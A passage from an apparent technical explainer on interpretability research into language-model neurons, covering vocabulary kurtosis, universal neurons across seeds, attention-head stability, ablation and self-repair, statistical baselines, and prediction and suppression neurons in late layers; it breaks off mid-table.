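$$\text{Var} = \mathbb{E}\left[(z-\mu)^2\right], \qquad \text{Skew} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right], \qquad \text{Kurt} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

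Variance measures the overall size of the effects. Skew is positive when the extreme effects are mostly increases and negative when they are mostly decreases. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens account for most of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues report kurtosis without subtracting 3, so a normal distribution has a value of 3 instead of zero.

For four invented neurons and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the values are:

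| Effect on the logits | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 100 tokens by 1 | 0.002 | 22 | 495 |
| Lowers 100 tokens by 1 | 0.002 | −22 | 495 |
| Raises 25,000 tokens by 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −2 |
| Normally distributed, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

High kurtosis identifies neurons that act on a small set of tokens. Skew separates prediction neurons, which raise those tokens' logits, from suppression neurons, which lower them. A neuron with almost no variance hardly affects the logits directly, as is typical of entropy neurons.

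Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tracked kurtosis during the training of OLMo-2 7B. It started near zero, as expected for random weights, rose sharply early on, and ended up highest in the later middle and final layers. They also checked neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

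Kurtosis raises deviations to the fourth power, so it is sensitive to a few unusual tokens. Some tokens almost never occur in training and keep embeddings of extreme length. Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude these "glitch tokens" because their search for high-kurtosis directions kept ending up at them.

### How large a cosine is by chance

Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, positive or negative. If we scale both vectors to length 1 and rotate the coordinates so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 1,024 coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/1,024, and the typical size of a coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{1024} = 1/32$.

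By this standard, a cosine of 0.15 is nearly five standard deviations from zero. But GPT-2 medium has 4.9 billion neuron-token pairs, and the largest of that many random cosines would be about 0.2. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be remarkable for a pair chosen in advance, but chance alone would produce one at the top of a list of all pairs.

Random directions are also a low baseline, because trained weights don't spread evenly over all directions. Conjecture found that the singular values of GPT-2's weight matrices fall off roughly as a power law, unlike those of a matrix with independent random entries. If the weights of two unrelated components lie in the same 256 dimensions, their typical cosine is 0.06, compared with 0.03 for random directions. Comparing a neuron with the other neurons in its layer helps correct for this.

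### The universality experiment

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether individual neurons recur under conditions that make recurrence as likely as possible. They used five GPT-2 medium models, labelled a to e, that have the same architecture and training data and differ only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. They did the same with five GPT-2 small models and with Pythia-160M, from a family that EleutherAI trained for research.

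They ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For every neuron in model a, they computed the Pearson correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in each of the other models. The correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Comparing two GPT-2 medium models involves almost 10 billion pairs of neurons.

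The best of 98,304 correlations will be above zero even for a neuron with no real counterpart. The other model might also contain the same information but spread it over many neurons. To correct for both, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer by a random matrix. This produces random mixtures of neurons, roughly as if someone had rotated the layer. They then looked for the best match among these mixtures and subtracted it. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average of this difference over the four other models:

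$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(p_{i,m} - q_{i,m}\right)$$

Here $p_{i,m}$ is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron of model $m$, and $q_{i,m}$ is its highest correlation with any of the random mixtures from that model. If a neuron's best match averages 0.8 and the best mixture averages 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if this value exceeds 0.5, and acknowledge that the threshold has no principled justification. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed (1.27%, though they print 1.23%), compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron's best correlation varied little among the four other models. The gap between the highest and the lowest averaged 0.05 for all neurons and 0.11 for universal ones, so a neuron with a close counterpart in one model usually has one in the others.

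They suggest that universality might decline in larger models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the universal share is more than three times as high in GPT-2 small as in Pythia-160M, though both have 36,864 neurons. The two models differ in their training data, use of dropout (randomly switching off part of the network during training) and position encoding. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these factors.

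### What universal neurons have in common

Universal neurons tend to have large weight norms and strongly negative input biases compared with other neurons in the same layer. The bias keeps them inactive on most tokens. The input to their nonlinearity is usually negative but occasionally very positive, which gives it a high skew and kurtosis over the text. (The kurtosis discussed above is computed over the vocabulary instead.) For other neurons, the same input is close to normally distributed.

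One would expect this profile from a neuron that detects one specific thing, but part of it may come from the use of Pearson correlation, which gives large deviations a lot of weight. Two neurons that spike on the same rare tokens therefore score highly even if they behave differently elsewhere.

To find out what universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token with a yes or no, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label removes:

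$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here $v$ is the activation, $y$ is the label and $\beta$ is the share of tokens with a "yes". The score is 1 if the label determines the activation completely. The tests and some manual inspection turned up these main families:

| Family | Fires on | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | one particular word or word piece | mostly the first two layers |
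| Alphabet (a kind of unigram neuron) | a single letter, and more weakly on tokens that start with it | not reported separately |
| Previous-token | the token after a particular token, such as a comma | most often layers 4–6 |
| Position | certain positions in the text, whatever the words | layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | negation, plurals, verb forms | throughout |
| Semantic | a topic or context, such as medicine, Japan or non-English text | not reported separately |

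At least one alphabet neuron passed the threshold for 18 of the 26 English letters. Unigram and position neurons are puzzling because the embeddings already encode each token's identity and position. Gurnee and colleagues think the unigram neurons provide an "extended" embedding with room for more information about each token.

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in their own model, including 105 that fire on the BOS token. One possible reason is that splitting a neuron can reduce the weight decay penalty. Two copies, each with half the output weights, together incur half the original penalty on output weights but twice the penalty on input weights. Another possible reason is that averaging several noisy copies gives a more reliable result. But very few of the apparent duplicates have nearly identical weights, so many may agree on common inputs and differ on rare ones.

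A neuron's best match in the other model is usually at about the same depth, even though the training procedure doesn't assign tasks to layers.

### Firing alike and doing the same job

The experiment compares what makes neurons fire, but outlier neurons stand out by their output weights, which are harder to compare across models. Each training run produces its own directions in the residual stream, so the cosine between output vectors from two models is meaningless. *SharedSAE* (2026) matched each coordinate of one language model's residual stream with its best counterpart in another and found a median correlation of only 0.14. A linear map fitted between the two streams explained about 61% of the variance on average, so the models share much of the information but store it in different coordinates.

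Comparing each neuron with its own model's unembedding avoids this problem, because the neuron's effects then cover the same list of tokens in every model with the same tokenizer. Statistics of these effects, such as kurtosis, can be compared even between models with different tokenizers. Gurnee and colleagues computed such statistics for every neuron in all five GPT-2 medium models. The pattern across layers was nearly the same in each model, with suppression neurons concentrated at the very end of the network.

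This shows that a role recurs, which is a weaker finding than a one-to-one match between neurons. Two models could each have a hundred suppression neurons in their last layers without any neuron in one model firing on the same texts as a neuron in the other. Two neurons that fire on the same texts could also write different vectors to the residual stream.

The same roles also appear in models beyond those in the experiment on seeds. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and Gerstner and Schütze found prediction and suppression neurons in the last layers of OLMo-7B, whose neurons are gated. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) covers models that run the same block of layers several times. Most have prediction and suppression neurons in the final part, which runs only once, though one model,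 Ouro, also has them in the repeated block.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and their fine-tuned versions share entropy neurons. This is weaker evidence that the same outliers recur, because the fine-tuned versions started from the base models' weights. It shows that the neurons survive further training, but not that they would form again in a model trained from scratch.

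### Recurrence in larger models and during training

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the activation test to models of up to about 30 billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. Because these models tokenize text differently, the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both tokenizers share. They count two neurons from different models as a match, and call them Rosetta neurons, if each correlates more strongly with the other than with any other neuron in that model. This rule sets no minimum correlation, so more neurons qualify than under a threshold of 0.5 excess correlation.

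They also compared pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their seed:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Before training, the same pairs had only 51 to 143 matches. Larger models have more recurring neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the network. The number of matches grows roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.68, so doubling the neurons gives about 60% more matches and reduces their share by a fifth. Across different model families, the exponents lie between about 0.5 and 0.7.

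Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for neurons. The feature of rank $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and $s_r$ measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. They assume that training comes close to solving

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

for a network with $N$ neurons and some constant $\kappa$. The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. At the optimum, the marginal benefit $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is equal for all features that get any of the budget, which gives $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ up to some rank $r_0$ and zero beyond it. The total then grows as $r_0^\beta$. Since it has to equal $\kappa N$, the number of well-isolated features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. These are the features that produce matching neurons, because different networks mix the remaining features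 in different ways.

Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. This agreement is a weak test of the model, because $\beta$ can be chosen to fit any exponent below 1. The model also makes a more specific prediction, that recurring neurons become more selective as language models grow. Dravid and colleagues did find this. The average vocabulary kurtosis of recurring neurons rises with model size, while that of the others stays near zero.

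Recurrence can also rise or fall during training. The two 410M Pythia models had 9,770 matches after 1,000 training steps, 3,787 after 10,000 and about 5,150 from 25,000 steps on. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) examined five GPT-2 small models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5 rose from 4.7% to 5.7%. Over 80% of the neurons above that threshold at one checkpoint were also above it at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

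### Do recurring neurons matter more?

Nandan and colleagues tested whether recurring neurons are important by setting all universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially. They report that doing the same to all non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small hardly needs 94% of its neurons, which is difficult to believe. The comparison is hard to interpret because they don't describe a control group of the same size as the universal group.

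Dravid and colleagues ran a better-controlled version in Pythia-160M. They zeroed 2,672 recurring neurons, about 7% of the total, and compared the effect with zeroing five random sets matched for size and distribution over layers. Zeroing the recurring neurons damaged the model's predictions far more, so as a group they matter more than average in this small model.

However, the control sets didn't have matching weight norms. Universal neurons tend to have large norms, and removing large-norm neurons would probably do more damage anyway, so the result doesn't show that recurrence matters independently of norm. Nandan and colleagues also found by far the largest effect when they removed universal neurons from the first layer, where many neurons identify the current token and every later layer depends on their output.

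Individual neurons can also recur without being very interesting, as with the 105 BOS neurons. The test misses any computation that each model performs with a different combination of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour. This conclusion goes further than their data, since a neuron can have a clear function in one model without a counterpart in another.

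### Attention heads across retraining

Among attention heads, those that recur less may even be more important. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 small architectures from scratch, using 50 seeds for each model with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each 12-layer GPT-2 small. They ran the models on 100 prompts and compared heads by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns. To measure a head's stability, they found the most similar head in the same layer of each model trained from another seed, then averaged those similarities.

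Heads in the first and last layers were the most stable. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5. The dip was deeper in models with more layers, and stability fell as prompts got longer. These scores probably overstate the similarity. Attention weights are never negative, so any two heads that mostly attend to the first token have a high cosine similarity. The neuron experiment subtracts a chance baseline, but Bali and colleagues don't.

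They then removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to be more important. The correlations within each layer were small and noisy, so this is only weak evidence that the most important heads are hard to find again, but it is a reason not to treat recurrence as a measure of importance.

Universal neurons have large weight norms, but heads were usually less stable in layers where their query weights were large. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. How much of a circuit recurs therefore depends partly on training choices that have little effect on a model's overall performance.

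The residual stream as a whole was much more stable than the heads that write to it, so separately trained models may compute similar information in different ways. A neuron that acts on a particular head in the middle layers may have no exact counterpart in another model, even if both models have neurons that act on some head in a similar way.

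## How do researchers test what a neuron does?

A product of weights gives only a hypothesis about what a neuron does, because it doesn't show which texts make the neuron fire, how strongly it fires or what later layers do with its output. For example, a neuron's output weights might closely match the tokens that represent years, but the neuron might fire so weakly that the model would predict years just as well without it.

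To test such a hypothesis, researchers run the model on a text, change the neuron's activation partway through and let the rest of the computation continue. They then compare the predictions with those of an ordinary run. If the activation changes from $a$ to $a'$, the residual stream changes from $x$ to

$$x' = x + (a' - a)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

### Choosing the new activation

| Intervention | New activation | What the result shows |
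|---|---|---|
| Fixing | a series of chosen values | what the neuron can do at each strength |
| Zero ablation | 0 | what changes without the neuron's output |
| Mean ablation | its average over many texts | what its variation between tokens contributes |
| Clipping to the mean | its average, but only where $a$ is higher | what its above-average firing contributes |
| Resample ablation | its value on another text | what depends on this particular text |
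| Path ablation | 0, but only in the input to one later component | what depends on that one connection |

Fixing a neuron's activation at high values makes its effect easy to see, but the neuron may never reach those values on real text. Gurnee and colleagues tested entropy neurons this way and cautioned that the test doesn't show that the model uses these neurons to regulate its confidence.

Zero ablation removes a neuron by setting its activation to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. If a neuron's activation is about 2 on every text, later components have learned to work with that constant contribution. Removing it gives them inputs unlike any they had in training. Mean ablation keeps the constant part by setting the activation to its average. For a neuron whose activation is 0 on 99 tokens out of 100 and 5 on the other,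 the mean is 0.05, so both methods set the activation to nearly the same value.

Mean ablation also raises any activation that was below the mean. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoided this in some experiments in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* by clipping, which leaves low activations unchanged. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions, so any remaining damage does not come from a badly chosen constant.

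Resample ablation uses a value that really occurs, but the result depends on which text the value comes from. Researchers can take advantage of this by choosing a pair of texts carefully. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes giving a single neuron the value it would have had if the sentence had a different subject. For example, one can run the model on "The key", give one neuron its activation from "The keys", and measure how far the prediction moves from "is" towards "are".

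In path ablation, one later component receives $x - a\,w_{\text{out}}$ while all the others still receive $x$. This method is the closest match to a virtual weight because both concern a single connection. Gurnee and colleagues used it to remove a neuron's output from the input of one attention head.

### Total and direct effects

Let $Y$ be a logit and let $M$ stand for everything the later components write. Since $M$ depends on the neuron's activation, one can write the logit as $Y(a, M(a))$. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ then has three effects:

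$$\text{total} = Y(a', M(a')) - Y(a, M(a))$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a))$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a, M(a))$$

The total effect includes every consequence of changing the neuron's output. To measure the direct effect, researchers make the change but hold the later components at the outputs they had in the ordinary run. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the neuron's original output but make the later components behave as if it had changed.

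These definitions come from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to gender bias in language models. In that study, the cause was a change to the prompt, and the neuron was the mediator, the intermediate step whose share of the effect the study measured. In an ablation, the neuron is instead the cause, and the later components are the mediators.

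What counts as direct depends on what one holds fixed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, fixed all later layers and the scale of the final normalisation. A neuron's direct effect on a logit is then the change in its activation times the matching entry of $W_U w_{\text{out}}$, divided by that scale. So the weights predict a direct effect, while an ordinary ablation measures a total effect. (To study entropy neurons, Stolfo and colleagues instead held only the LayerNorm scale fixed.)

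In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that this sum may not hold in a neural network under the usual definitions, because a nonlinearity can make the result of one change depend on the other.

### When a second neuron compensates

Suppose neurons A and B both raise the same logit by 1 per unit of activation. A's activation, $a_A$, is 2. B is in a later layer, and its activation is $2.5 - 0.75\,a_A$, or zero if that is negative. The virtual weight from A to B is therefore −0.75, and B's activation in the ordinary run is 1.

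| What one removes | A adds | B adds | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 | – |
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Only A's path to the logit | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Only A's path to B | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

Ablating A has a total effect of only −0.5, although A contributes 2, because an indirect effect of +1.5 partly offsets the direct effect of −2. Someone who ranked the neurons by ablation would conclude that B matters twice as much as A, even though A contributes twice as much as B in the ordinary run. Ablating both has an effect of −3, which is double the sum of the effects of ablating each separately.

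If the constant in B's activation were 1 instead of 2.5, B would be inactive until someone ablated A. Ablating only B would therefore change nothing, and B would look irrelevant.

### Self-repair in language models

In real models, later layers can partly compensate for an ablated layer. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that regrew lost heads.

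Dropout can't be a necessary cause of this, because the model in this study was trained without it. An earlier guess was that models learn this from dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many later layers of several model families, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss.

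Part of it comes from the final LayerNorm, which isn't compensating for anything in particular. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no later component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

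With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct effect of −0.5, the first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51. The 2% change in the divisor therefore reduces the drop in the logit from 0.5 to 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. It applies even in the last layer, where no other component is left to respond.

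Another part of the repair comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding $-0.7x$, ablating the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

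GPT-2 Small's circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary has well-documented backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating the circuit's three main mover heads lowers the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while eight backup heads raise their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate ablations combined.

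Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with the main heads in place and then with them removed, and ranking the heads by how much that effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking based only on the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, the score fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular main heads rather than to damage in general.

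Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, a connection that is already active before any ablation. In the toy example, B's activation falls by 0.75 for each unit of A in the ordinary run too, so removing A raises B without any special response to damage. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely.

They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to label statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons in steps from their activation on a statement to their activation on a matching statement of the opposite kind. They call the position on this scale the dose:

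$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{(a - a')/2}$$

Here $v$ is the activation they set, $a$ and $a'$ are the neuron's activations on the two statements, and $m$ is the midpoint. The dose is 1 for the ordinary activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 for the opposite statement's activation. The contributions of 68 of the 81 later units reliably rose or fell with the dose, roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those 68 contributed more as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well.

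On this scale, zero ablation can be mild on one prompt and extreme on another. If a neuron has activations of 3 and 1 on the two statements, setting it to zero on the first is a dose of −2. If the activations are 2.1 and 1.9, setting it to zero is a dose of −20.

The size of each unit's response also correlated with how well its input weights matched the main neurons' output weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This supports using weight composition to look for compensating neurons. The case for a single explanation is weaker because the main evidence comes from one task, measured at one token, and from units that Ahmad and colleagues had selected because they write truth-related words. Changes in normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, but Rushing and Nanda's results suggest that normalisation plays a larger role on ordinary text.

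### What to compare the result with

Removing almost any neuron changes the model's predictions a little, so researchers need a baseline for comparison. They usually use random neurons from the same layer, but these should also have similar weight norms. A neuron with a larger output weight norm changes the residual stream more per unit of activation, whatever direction it writes in. Gurnee and colleagues compared their entropy neuron, which has a very large norm, with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding the 10% with the largest norms. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from the norm alone.

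Researchers can test whether the direction of a neuron's output weights matters by keeping its activations and replacing those weights with a random vector of the same length. If the effect stays the same, the match between the neuron and the later component can't be the reason for it.

Testing every neuron in a model can also produce many false discoveries. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so a test that wrongly accepts 5% of ineffective neurons could produce about 4,900 false discoveries. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests, so here it accepts only p-values below about 0.0000005. This makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it misses many real effects.

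The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) used it to compare clusters of neurons with random groups. One sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_k \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m}$$

and accepts the first $k$ results, where $\alpha$ is the share of false discoveries one will tolerate. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, the procedure accepts three results and Bonferroni accepts one. The basic version assumes independent tests, which is doubtful for neurons that have near-duplicates in the same model.

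A simpler safeguard is to choose a neuron using one set of texts and measure its effect on held-out texts, because the largest measured effect among thousands of neurons is probably partly due to chance.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It cites studies in which common methods, including circuit discovery, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

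Its own experiments use probes, simple models trained to predict something from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on information from its input, which a probe can detect. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

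The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state exactly what they want to explain, report how uncertain the answer is, and run the same analysis on networks that can't contain the mechanism. With $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05 for a claim made in advance. If researchers instead found the neuron by searching through 98,304 of them, they should compare the highest score in the trained model with the highest score in each random network, so that both scores come from the same kind of search.

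Comparing outlier neurons with neurons in random networks is a fairly easy test. Vocabulary kurtosis rises during training, so many trained neurons would pass. Passing would show that training produced the outlier, but not that the model uses it. A harder test keeps the trained weights but randomly rotates a layer's output vectors before multiplying them by the unembedding. The rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, and removes only their alignment with the vocabulary.

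Several explanations may fit the data equally well, and more statistics won't always show which is right. In one example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. A circuit with only the first unit reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit with only the second. To show that both units affect the output, researchers have to force each one on while the input is off. Until they do, they should report all the circuits that fit.

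### Evidence for a minimal circuit

A claim that a neuron and a later component form a circuit should start with a weight composition that is unusual even after accounting for the number of pairs searched. The weights should then give a specific prediction, including the sign of the effect. For two neurons, the virtual weight and the first neuron's activation determine how much the second neuron's input changes (ignoring LayerNorm), so confirming that change is a weak test. Path ablation can show whether the change alters the second neuron's activation enough to affect the model's output, without disturbing the first neuron's other connections.

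Researchers must also show that the neuron has this effect on text the model would normally see, at activations the neuron reaches by itself. Gurnee and colleagues couldn't establish this for entropy neurons because they set the activations to fixed values. Stolfo and colleagues later mean-ablated such neurons (replaced their activations with the average) on 25,600 tokens of ordinary web text and compared them with 100 randomly chosen neurons, which is much better evidence that the model uses them.

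## How do late neurons raise or lower the odds of particular tokens?

The simplest circuit consists of one neuron in the last MLP layer and the unembedding. Only the final LayerNorm comes between them, so an activation of $a$ changes the logits by about $a\,W_U w_{\text{out}}/s$, where $s$ is the number LayerNorm divides by.

Suppose this raises the logit of every token in some set by $\delta$ and leaves all other logits alone. If the set had a total probability of $p$, its new probability $p'$ satisfies

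$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{\delta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The neuron multiplies the odds of the whole set by $e^\delta$. If years have a combined probability of 10%, a $\delta$ of 2 raises it to 45%, and a $\delta$ of −2 lowers it to 1.5%. The ratio between the probabilities of "1850" and "1970" stays the same, so other components have to determine which year is more likely.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

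Gurnee and colleagues also applied their automatic tests for token properties to neurons' logit effects instead of their activations. They found three common patterns, which the variance, skew and kurtosis of the effects can identify automatically:

| Type | Logit effects | Example in GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | high kurtosis, positive skew | raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050 (years) |
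| Suppression | high kurtosis, negative skew | lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis |
| Partition | high variance | raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest |

In GPT-2's vocabulary, a token for the start of a word usually includes the space before it. The partition neuron in the table therefore shifts probability between starting a new word and continuing the current one. High variance can also have other causes. For example, Stolfo and colleagues describe token frequency neurons, which make common or rare tokens more likely.

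Only differences between logits matter, so lowering the logits of 100 tokens by 1 is the same as raising the other 50,157 by 1. Suppression lowers the logits of a small group of tokens relative to the rest, while prediction raises them.

Almost all universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium belong to one of these types. How common the types are overall depends on the cutoffs. Using very strict cutoffs, Gerstner and Schütze classified 1,319 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons as prediction neurons and 410 as suppression neurons. They set the number of partition neurons at 1,000 in advance. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) reports nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer in Microsoft's Phi models, at least three times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

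The split between prediction and suppression is also less certain in OLMo-7B, because its neurons are gated and their activations can have either sign. One neuron's output weights point away from the token "when". Its strongest activations are negative and promote "when", but in other contexts its activations are positive and suppress it. Gerstner and Schütze guessed each neuron's usual sign from the angle between its two input vectors, but they don't consider this guess very reliable.

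### Promotion first, suppression last

Gurnee and colleagues found that in all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the middle of the network, then suddenly give way to suppression neurons at the very end.

Tied embeddings can't be the cause of this pattern, because it largely holds in Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Results from GPT-2 alone couldn't rule this cause out, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both. A GPT-2 neuron whose output weights match the row for "Paris" might be recording that the current token is "Paris" rather than predicting "Paris" as the next token.

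Lad and colleagues found that the share of prediction neurons peaks about 85% of the way through the network, or around layer 20 of 24. They compared this with results from the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model ended there. These intermediate predictions start to approach the final one much faster at about the depth where prediction neurons become common. They keep approaching it in the last layers, where prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. This is only a correlation across layers, and other things also change with depth, such as the size of the MLP layers' outputs.

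The looped model Ouro has, in its repeated block, neurons that raise or lower the odds of particular tokens. This suggests that their position depends on how close the residual stream is to a token prediction rather than on depth itself. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* links their position to evidence that the stream comes close to a prediction at the end of each pass through the block. The first layers of the next pass then have to undo this.

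These results revise Geva and colleagues' 2022 argument that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts, with each neuron's output weights favouring a small set of related tokens. Gurnee and colleagues limit the claim to late layers and add that those layers also suppress concepts. They suggest that the model first proposes likely tokens and then sharpens or corrects the resulting distribution.

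The late corrections can also make predictions worse. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that the last MLP layer of Qwen2.5-3B removes about 8% of probability mass from the correct answer in a character-counting test. The measurement covers the whole layer, so it doesn't show that suppression neurons are responsible.

### Why suppression neurons fire before the tokens they suppress

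Gurnee and colleagues found that, surprisingly, suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years, for example, fires more often when the next token is a year. Their explanation is that these neurons fire when such a token is plausible but not certain.

A made-up example shows how this could improve the model. Suppose that in certain contexts the earlier components give years a total probability of 95%, but a year follows only 80% of the time. A neuron that fires in these contexts and lowers the logits of all years by 1.56 brings the estimate down to the correct 80%. With the loss as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome (a year or not), the results are:

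| What comes next | How often | Loss without the neuron | Loss with the neuron |
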